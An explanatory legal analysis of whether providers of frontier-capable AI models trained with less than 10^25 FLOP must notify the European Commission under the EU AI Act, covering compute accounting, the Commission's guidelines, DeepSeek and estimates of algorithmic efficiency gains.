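# Notifying the EU of frontier-level AI models trained below the compute threshold

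## What does the AI Act ask of providers of the most advanced models?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. Most of it deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that screens job applicants, and a company's obligations for these depend largely on what its product is for. Chapter V covers the models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini, on which companies build these products. One model can end up inside thousands of products, so its purpose is a poor guide to the harm it could do. The EU therefore regulates models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's research service explains in *AI Act* (2025).

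Every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must produce some documentation. Companies with the most capable models must also identify and reduce large-scale risks, and notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, that they have such a model. A model counts as one of the most capable once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, unless its provider can show otherwise. The difficult case is a model that is just as capable but took fewer operations to train.

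In July 2026, the EU amended the Act by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the classification of models, the duties of their providers or the fines. The only paragraph it changed in Chapter V covers how the Commission assesses codes of practice, and the 2024 text of Articles 51 to 55 is still current.

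### The terms

Four definitions carry most of the weight, all of them in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*.

A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition applies regardless of how the company markets the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping until they reach the market.

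That definition contains no number, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest one. Training compute above 10^23 operations indicates a general-purpose model if the model can also generate language, or images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model that took 10^24 operations to train is not general-purpose if it only does transcription well, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it turns out to be broadly competent. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

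A provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or for free. Article 2, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers providers based outside the EU, for example in California or Hangzhou.

High-impact capabilities are capabilities at least equal to those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This is a relative test. It contains no list of dangerous skills and no fixed level of performance, so the line moves whenever somebody releases a better model. (Which models count as "most advanced" is a problem of its own.)

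Systemic risk is a risk specific to those high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. The examples in the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) are lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, difficulty controlling autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale.

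### Counting compute

The 10^25 in the Act is a count of floating-point operations, or FLOP. Floating-point numbers are a computer's version of scientific notation: a whole number of fixed precision, scaled by an exponent. Adding or multiplying two of them is one operation. (FLOP per second, a measure of how fast a chip runs, is a different quantity with a confusingly similar abbreviation.)

For a language model there is a standard rule of thumb:

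training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, roughly words or parts of words, on which it trains. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token the model processes in training. To make its prediction, the model multiplies by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 more. The rule leaves out some smaller computations. For models that use only some of their parameters on any given token, only those active parameters are counted.

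Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The compute is about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 63% of the threshold. The same model would exceed the threshold if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

That covers only the main training run. The Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute, which according to recital 111 (recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law) includes other work meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A provider whose main run uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has to add the compute used for this other work.

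### How a model enters the stricter class

The Act calls models in the upper tier "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is in this tier if it meets either of two conditions in *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission.

Under the capability condition in Article 51(1)(a), the model is in the class if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by an evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a score. Article 51 does not specify which benchmark to use or what score counts as high-impact.

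Article 51(2) makes that condition easier to apply by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. As the provision is worded, passing the threshold is only evidence for the finding that Article 51(1)(a) requires, although people often describe the threshold as the definition of the class.

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model that it decides has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a). It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises it. Annex XIII sets out the criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the first three as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of compute. The rest, in the copy at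 artificialintelligenceact.eu, are the kinds of input and output the model handles, its results on benchmarks, its autonomy and access to tools, its market impact and its number of users. A model is presumed to have a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This figure measures reach, so a model can meet or miss it regardless of how capable it is.

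The legislators included designation because they did not expect the compute threshold to catch every model that poses systemic risks. The European Commission acknowledged in its 2024 answers that some models below the threshold may pose such risks too, for example because of their reach or because of scaffolding, the software that developers build around a model so that it can use tools and work through long tasks.

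*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online text, requires a provider whose model meets the capability condition to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks of the condition being met or of learning that it will be. A closer reading of the text is needed to tell whether this duty applies to models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission is not convinced, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

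### Duties, fines and dates

All providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give necessary information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

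According to the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not, under certain conditions, have to supply the documentation. This exemption ends once the model is classified as having systemic risk, so the provider must then supply the documentation as well as meet the new duties.

Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the Act's rules for models. The office can request information, demand access to a model to test it, require measures against a risk, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines, which the European Commission's online text of *Article 101* caps at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The ceiling is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. The Omnibus gave mid-sized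 firms the lower of the two available ceilings for fines under Article 99, which mostly concern AI systems, but Article 101 contains no such relief.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence is easy to imagine above 10^25 FLOP, because a provider can count the operations it uses in training. Below that threshold, negligence would presumably depend on what the provider knew, or should have known, about how its model compares with others. The Commission must share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear its response before deciding, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

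The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the consultancy Projective Group. The start of enforcement may have changed less than it sounds. The Commission writes on its AI Act Service Desk that the AI Office still regards "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice, and may use its formal powers where those are not enough. The Commission adds that most of the relevant providers have signed the voluntary code of practice, which explains how to meet the duties.

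### Why the legislators counted compute

If capability is what matters, why write a number of arithmetic operations into the law at all?

Recital 111 describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the state of the art when the Act entered into force. It calls for an "initial threshold" of compute, which the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve and should supplement with benchmarks and indicators. Under the recital, both thresholds and benchmarks should be strong predictors of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

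The European Commission's guidelines give more practical reasons for using compute. The reasons concern the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but they also apply to the higher one. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in a single figure, so there is no need for a separate threshold for each, and providers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission also calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and leaves open the possibility of changing its approach.

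The best argument for using compute as a proxy is probably that a company knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips. It cannot know as reliably what the finished model will be able to do, and according to the recital, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release. A duty to notify within two weeks works much better with a quantity that the provider can calculate in advance.

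The compute threshold's weakness is that it measures the compute used to train a model, while the legal test concerns the model's capabilities. The legislators saw this, so Article 51(3) instructs the Commission to adopt delegated acts when necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. These are binding measures that fill in or update parts of a law, and the Commission can use them to move the compute threshold or to add benchmarks and indicators. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three.

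The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Article 51(3) refers to "thresholds" in both of the preceding paragraphs, although paragraph 1, which covers capability, has none. The European Commission has said the AI Office intends to clarify how it will classify models, drawing on a research project at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

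The legal test is therefore capability, but the only number the Act attaches to capability is an amount of compute. At 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is not presumed to have high-impact capabilities. If it nonetheless matches the most advanced models, it has those capabilities by definition, and on the plain wording of Article 51(1)(a) it belongs in the stricter class. Its provider can easily calculate the compute, but the Act sets no score for judging whether the model matches the most advanced ones. It refers only to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies".

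## Must a provider below 10^25 FLOP notify at all?

In practice, a provider does not need to notify the European Commission of a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission writes on its AI Act Service Desk that such providers "are not expected to notify" it unless it has designated the model. The Act itself is less clear. Article 52(1) contains no compute threshold, and a provider that took it literally would conclude that it must notify the Commission of the 70-billion-parameter model, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if that model matches the most advanced models.

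There are two ways to read the article. On the broad reading, capability triggers the duty, and compute is just one way of showing capability. On the narrow reading, a provider only has to notify once its model meets a requirement that raises a legal presumption, which at present means the compute threshold. (A presumption is a rule under which proof of one fact, here the compute, stands in for proof of another, here the capability, until the provider shows otherwise.)

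### The case for the broad reading

In the European Commission's online text of Article 52(1), the duty to notify arises when a model "meets the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", which is having high-impact capabilities. The compute threshold appears only in Article 51(2), which Article 52(1) does not cite. If the legislators had wanted compute alone to trigger notification, they could have cited it. The Commission's web editors also seem to have read the article broadly. Their summary above the text requires notification within two weeks after a model meets "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities", although they note that the summaries are not legally binding.

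The purpose of notification also favours the broad reading. According to Recital 112, reproduced alongside the article in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, early notice helps the AI Office anticipate which models with systemic risk will reach the market and lets providers engage with it early. The recital describes this as especially important for planned open-source releases, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release. These reasons do not depend on compute. If anything, the AI Office needs the warning more for a capable model below the threshold, because training compute alone would not alert it to the model.

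One objection to a duty to notify below the threshold rests on the wording of the capability condition. Article 51(1)(a) refers to capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies", and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines say it will specify those tools further in delegated acts. It does not appear to have adopted any such act. Perhaps, then, no model can yet meet the condition directly, but only through the presumption in Article 51(2).

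This argument would let the Commission prevent the Act's main test from applying indefinitely by never adopting a delegated act. Nothing in the word "appropriate" makes the condition wait for one, and Article 51(3) requires the Commission to "supplement" benchmarks and indicators, which suggests that evaluation can start without the Commission's additions.

### The case for the narrow reading

Recital 112 describes the duty differently from the article. It says a provider should notify within two weeks of the model meeting "the requirements that lead to the presumption", or of it becoming known that the model will meet them. In Article 51(2), the compute count leads to the presumption, and it is distinct from the high-impact capabilities that the law presumes.

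The recital does not fit the narrow reading perfectly, because it describes a different presumption. Under the recital, a model that meets "the applicable threshold for high-impact capabilities" should be presumed to have systemic risk. A supporter of the broad reading could therefore argue that having the capabilities is itself one of the requirements that lead to the presumption. The legislators also called early notice "especially relevant" for the FLOP threshold, which does not limit it to that threshold.

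The European Commission built its own rule on the recital's phrase. Under paragraph 30 of the guidelines, a provider must notify when its model meets a requirement that gives rise to the presumption of high-impact capabilities, or when it becomes known that the model will do so. Footnote 6 lists the possible requirements. Unless a delegated act changes the thresholds or adds to the benchmarks and indicators, there are two: the model passes the compute threshold, or it results from a sufficiently large modification of a model with high-impact capabilities. According to footnote 7, nothing else triggers the duty to notify. (Footnote 6 gets its cross-references wrong. It places the compute threshold in Article 52(1), when it is in Article 51(2), and the rule on modifications in paragraph 60, when it is in paragraph 63. The meaning is clear anyway.)

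The rule on modified models counts against the narrow reading. Article 51 contains no presumption about modifications, so the Commission must have added that one itself. If a requirement that isn't in the legislation can trigger the duty to notify, it is harder to argue that capability, which is in the legislation, cannot.

Article 52(2) gives the narrow reading better support. It allows a provider to argue that its model, "although it meets that requirement", exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The Commission lets providers use this procedure to show that their model does not have high-impact capabilities. That makes sense if "that requirement" means the compute threshold, but if it means high-impact capabilities, the provider would have to accept that its model has them while arguing that it does not.

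The Court of Justice has held since the 1990s that recitals have no binding force and cannot justify departing from an article's wording. They can help a court interpret an ambiguous article, but Article 52(1) is not very ambiguous about what triggers notification. The doubt comes from the phrase about a requirement that "becomes known" in advance, which suits a planned quantity much better than a tested one. The broad reading probably fits the wording better, while the narrow reading probably better reflects how the legislators imagined the procedure. A provider deciding what to file this month will mostly care what the Commission intends to enforce.

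### In the class, with no duty to say so

The Commission's guidelines are hard to reconcile on this point. Under paragraph 27, a model is in the stricter class as soon as it meets either condition in Article 51(1), and its provider must then comply with the relevant obligations. One of those conditions is simply having the capabilities, so if the 70-billion-parameter model matches the most advanced models, its provider must comply with all of Article 55. Under footnote 7, however, the provider has nothing to notify.

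This arrangement is odd, though not strictly a contradiction. Many laws, such as speed limits, impose duties without requiring people to announce that they are subject to them. But providers here must report serious incidents to the AI Office, so the office might first learn that a model is in the class when something has gone badly wrong.

Paragraphs 45 and 46 also make it hard to say when the stricter duties begin, because the date depends on the grounds for designation. If the Commission designates a model on the criteria in Annex XIII, the duties start when it informs the provider. If it designates a model whose provider failed to notify in breach of Article 52(1), the duties apply retroactively from when the model met the capability condition, and the Commission may fine the provider.

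Suppose a model reaches the frontier on 1 March and the Commission designates it on 1 October. If the designation is under Annex XIII, the provider has no overdue obligations on that date, but if the provider failed to notify when it had to, it is already seven months behind on its evaluations, mitigation and incident reports.

If footnote 7 is right, a provider below the threshold that has not modified somebody else's model cannot have breached Article 52(1). The Commission could then designate the provider's model but not back-date its duties. Back-dated duties would apply to companies that pass 10^25 FLOP and do not notify the Commission. This would explain paragraphs 45 and 46, but paragraph 27 still dates the duties from 1 March.

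The Service Desk answer avoids the problem by going further than the footnotes. It is one of a set of questions and answers that the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* announced ahead of enforcement in August 2026. The European Commission does not expect providers below the threshold to notify or to comply with the safety and security obligations unless it has designated their model. Under paragraph 27 and Article 51(1)(a), however, those obligations apply without a Commission decision. "Not expected" makes sense as a statement about enforcement, but it is hard to derive from the Act.

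In a separate Q&A on the guidelines, the European Commission calls the capability condition the "compute threshold condition". On that reading, a capable model below the threshold does not meet Article 51(1)(a) and can be classified as a model with systemic risk only by designation.

For a model that matches the frontier on less than 10^25 FLOP and is not a modification of another company's model, the texts give these answers:

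| Text | Must the provider notify? | When do the stricter duties start? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 51(1)(a) and 52(1), read literally | Yes | When the model has the capabilities |
| Guidelines, paragraph 27 | Not covered | When the model has the capabilities |
| Guidelines, footnotes 6 and 7 | No | Not covered |
| Guidelines, paragraph 46, for an Annex XIII designation | Not covered | When the provider learns of the designation |
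| Service Desk answer | No, unless designated | Only after designation |

### When would the two weeks start?

The two weeks can start either when the model meets the requirement or when "it becomes known that it will be met".

A provider usually knows that a model will cross the compute threshold before it does, because the European Commission expects the provider to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run, the long stage of training that gives a model its general capabilities. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins, possibly months before the model is finished. If it does not, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute for as long as the model is in use, because the Commission treats all later development by the same provider as work on the same model.

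A provider can therefore cross the threshold after release. If it releases a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and then schedules another 10^24 FLOP of training, the total will be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and the notification period starts. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission accepts a 30% error margin in compute estimates, so a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP may be over the threshold.

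Capability is different, because a provider mostly finds out what a model can do by testing it once it exists. Suppose training ends on 1 March, and tests completed on 20 March show that the model matches the best available. If the two weeks run from when the model had the capabilities, they ended on 15 March, before the provider had its results. If they run from when the provider knew, it has until 3 April. The wording favours the earlier date, since the phrase about knowledge only concerns requirements that a model *will* meet. But a deadline that can pass before anybody knows the requirement has been met is hard to defend, and a court would probably try to avoid that reading.

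A provider may be able to forecast that its model will match the frontier. In a scaling analysis, companies train a series of smaller models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the full-sized run. The Commission accepts such forecasts from providers above the threshold who want to show that their models are not among the most advanced, so it would be hard for the Commission to reject them as evidence that a model is among the most advanced.

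Besides forecasting its own model's score, a provider must also forecast its competitors' progress, because high-impact capabilities are relative to the best models. If it expects in January to match today's leader by May, it must guess what competitors will release in the meantime. A forecast is also weaker than knowledge, but the Commission has already loosened the knowledge requirement for compute. Under paragraph 31 of the guidelines, a notification may be due once the provider can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. Applied to capability, the same standard would cover any ambitious developer with a promising forecast, including those whose models turn out to be disappointing.

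Article 52(1) also does not say who has to know. It is presumably the provider, since Recital 112 is about what providers are able to know. That gives companies a reason not to test their models, because a company that does not test has nothing to notify. This incentive may be limited in practice, since companies like to advertise their scores. A company that launches a model by comparing it favourably with the market leaders will struggle to claim later that it did not know how capable the model was.

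If the broad reading is correct, the most workable starting point for the notification period is probably the day the provider has test results, its own or someone else's, that would lead a careful company to conclude that the model matches the most advanced ones. The Act does not state this rule.

### What would the provider have to send?

Article 52(1) requires the notification to include the information needed to demonstrate that the model has met the requirement. For compute, this can be a short document. The European Commission asks for the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of how the provider calculated it, including any approximations.

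The provider submits the notification through EU SEND, the European Commission's platform for confidential documents. The Commission's web page explaining the procedure, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, refers to notifications under Articles 51(2) and 52(2), which cover the compute presumption and the procedure for contesting it. The page does not mention Article 51(1)(a), the capability condition.

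The Commission has published no instructions for a notification based on capability, which is consistent with its view that no such notification can be due at present. The closest guidance is paragraph 35 of the guidelines, written for providers above the threshold who want to contest their classification. There the Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises adding anything else that bears on capability: the model's architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, how the provider selected and processed the data, the training techniques, the types of input and output, expected tool use and expected context length (how much text the model can take in at once).

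A provider could reuse that list for a capability notification, but it would also need comparable results for the most advanced models. It may not be able to get them all, because it can test competitors' models only as far as those competitors give it access.

The burden of proof would also differ. Above the threshold, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the provider has to bring arguments "manifestly calling into question" that presumption. Below it, compute creates no presumption, so if a provider does not notify and the Commission disagrees, the Commission would presumably have to show that the model has those capabilities. A provider that does notify gives the Commission the evidence for putting its model in the stricter class.

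If the provider also contested the classification, the duties would apply while the Commission considered its arguments. The provider could not use its safety measures as an argument, because in the Commission's view a model still poses the risks that those measures mitigate.

### How far can a provider rely on the guidance?

The guidelines restrain the Commission to some extent, though they do not bind providers or the Court of Justice. The Court has held in competition cases that when the Commission publishes rules on how it will act, departing from them without good reason can breach the principles of equal treatment and legitimate expectations. A provider below the threshold that relied on footnote 7 and did not notify would therefore have a reasonable defence against a fine, even if the broad reading is correct. It would have a weaker defence against having to comply with the duties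 themselves, because guidelines cannot change what the Act requires.

The Court may never decide which reading is correct. A case would most likely start with a provider challenging a fine or a designation, and the Commission has no reason to fine anyone under the broad reading as long as it accepts the narrow one.

The European Commission could still change its position, and it has promised to review its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as technology and the market develop. In May 2026, the download page for the guidelines still listed only the text of 18 July 2025. The footnotes received little public debate because, according to Orrick, the working paper on which the Commission consulted in spring 2025 did not address notification in detail.

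Footnotes 6 and 7 also apply only "in the absence of a delegated act", and such an act has been under discussion for more than a year. The journalist Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that the Commission would brief member states in September 2025 on plans to update the threshold, and that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models looked set to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

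A delegated act could change which providers must notify. If the Commission uses one to add a benchmark score that triggers the presumption, providers below 10^25 FLOP could have a duty to notify even on the narrow reading. If it only raises the compute threshold, more providers will fall outside that duty, however capable their models are.

### Has anyone notified?

As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor any established news outlet appears to have reported a notification or designation of a model below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission also does not seem to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires.

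An obvious candidate was DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open model became famous in January 2025. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that DeepSeek "has shown that frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". Given the Act's definition, he came close to conceding that DeepSeek's model had high-impact capabilities.

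The duty to notify did not apply yet. Regnier mentioned adjusting the threshold, adding benchmarks and designating models based on their capabilities, but did not suggest that the duty would cover such a model. Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' legal news service, thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider DeepSeek for designation whether or not it met the threshold. The AI Office was also monitoring the company closely over concerns such as government surveillance, military applications and misuse, according to an internal document described in MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. The Commission does not seem to have designated DeepSeek since.

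The Commission has had its full powers of investigation only since August 2026. The scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission published *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that summer. The press release also announced a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with model providers. This tool may matter more below the threshold than above it, because an employee who has seen a model's internal test results knows things that a compute estimate would not reveal.

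On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers from the requests that the office expects companies to have already checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk. The first real test of enforcement has instead been about incidents at AI labs, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

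The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that nobody has notified. Providers submit their documents confidentially, so if a company notified the Commission of a capable model below the threshold just to be safe, the public might not know until the Commission publishes its list.

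## How can a model trained with less compute match the frontier?

DeepSeek is also the clearest example of a company getting close to the frontier on little compute. R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025, is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, which the company had released a month earlier. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 has about 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute then gives:

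6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The main training run for DeepSeek's V3 used a third of the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That figure leaves out the later training that turned V3 into R1, but this later stage would have needed about twice as much compute as the main run to bring the total to the threshold.

R1 came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months of o1's release. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, says this is easier to explain if training methods improve severalfold each year. It adds that distillation, meaning training on another model's outputs, may have helped a lot.

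### Where the savings come from

A training method is more algorithmically efficient if it needs less compute to reach a given level of capability. If a new method needs only a fifth of the compute that an old one did, a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP produces a model as good as the old method did with 10^25. Researchers multiply the actual compute by the efficiency gain to get the effective compute, which here is 10^25 FLOP. The Act counts only the actual operations, so a provider can raise its effective compute through more efficient methods without getting closer to the threshold.

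V3 saves compute partly through its architecture. It is a mixture-of-experts model: much of the network consists of small sub-networks, the experts, and a routing mechanism picks a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total. If it had used all of them for every token, the same training data would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold. (The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model would not need 671 billion parameters to be as good as V3.)

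Newer Chinese models use the same design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor to V3 that also puts experts in the first few layers, which were conventional in V3. Kimi K3, which Moonshot (月之暗面) released in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, according to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. Moonshot says in its announcement, *Kimi K3开放日*, that K3's design changes yield about 2.5 times as much capability per unit of compute as before.

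Better data may matter more than better architecture. V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so a tenfold improvement every year would make its methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI argues that the two models' algorithms are too similar to explain a factor of that size, and that much of the gain probably came from data. Developers used to train on largely uncurated web pages, but now they filter heavily, adjust the mix of sources and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, but it does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which offsets some of this saving.

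After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the training strengthens whatever worked. The gains can be large. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, discusses pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before this stage. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports the post's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902. The three scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

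*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. This training presumably counts towards cumulative compute too, so it helps a provider stay below the threshold only if it takes less compute than further pre-training to reach the same capability. It may well take less, given an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025), listed by Epoch AI, that early reasoning models were roughly ten times as efficient on GPQA and MATH, two tests of science and mathematics.

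### Computation that no threshold counts

A model can also use more compute when it answers, by reasoning at length or trying a problem many times. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, points out that some models now keep improving as their compute on a task grows well beyond the most they used on any one task in training.

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a 100,000-token answer from a model of V3's size takes about 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^5 = 7.4 × 10^15 FLOP. About 450 million such answers would use as much compute as V3's main training run. None of that compute would count towards the threshold if users requested the answers after release.

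Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU threshold, the revoked US threshold and the UK's emerging approach attach no obligations to inference, the computation a model does in use. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 in one that makes heavy use of inference. Ansari offers this hundredfold reduction as an illustration and gives no measurement.

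The size of the effect is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a speed-up in AI progress to the months when developers began to use more inference, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning at about the same time. One of its four measures showed no speed-up, and on that measure, models get only five attempts and no outside tools. The leading developers use the same techniques, so extra inference closes the gap only if the weaker model gets more of it than its rivals. The provider or its customers have to pay for the extra inference with every answer.

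### How fast does efficiency improve?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At a factor of 3, reaching the same capability takes a third of the compute it took a year earlier.

The low figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a standard equation for a model's loss, L:

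L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Ho and colleagues assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more effective over time at a constant exponential rate, and estimated the rates that best fitted the losses of real models. On their central estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year.

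The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that uses a simpler method. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes training after pre-training. It draws a line through the models that reached a given level of capability with the least compute at the time. If that line falls by 1.22 a year on a base-10 logarithmic scale, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^1.22, or about 17, each year. The post's main analysis gives a yearly factor of 16 to 60.

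Other estimates lie between the two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common scale even if they never took the same tests, and its main method gives a sixfold gain per year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also used a statistical model and estimated a threefold gain. Epoch AI collects all of these estimates in an essay, whose author guesses a tenfold gain for all training combined but admits that the answer might change from day to day.

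| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Line through the most efficient models | 20× (overall guess) | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI | Judgement based on the others | 10× | 2× to 50× |

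Every range in the table contains both 3 and 20, so the estimates conflict less than their central figures suggest.

Part of the difference comes from what each estimate covers. The threefold estimate from Ho and colleagues covers only the period up to 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, which produced many recent gains. Even estimates that match can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares several estimates of around 3 times a year, one of which measures the fall in the price of using models rather than in the compute needed to train them.

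The estimate also depends on which models are compared. Critics on the forum LessWrong objected that the steepest trend lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* start from models that used compute wastefully, such as Grok 3, which makes almost any successor look efficient. At capability levels without those models, the gain is still 16 to 26 times a year. One commenter thought this rate reasonable, if perhaps slightly high, for reaching a given benchmark score, but expected it to overstate real progress because developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks.

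With so few models, comparing a single pair can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If training efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve 244 million-fold (5^12) in a year. The statistical models avoid such results through stronger assumptions, such as that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the true growth rate as much as nine times slower than one of these papers estimates.

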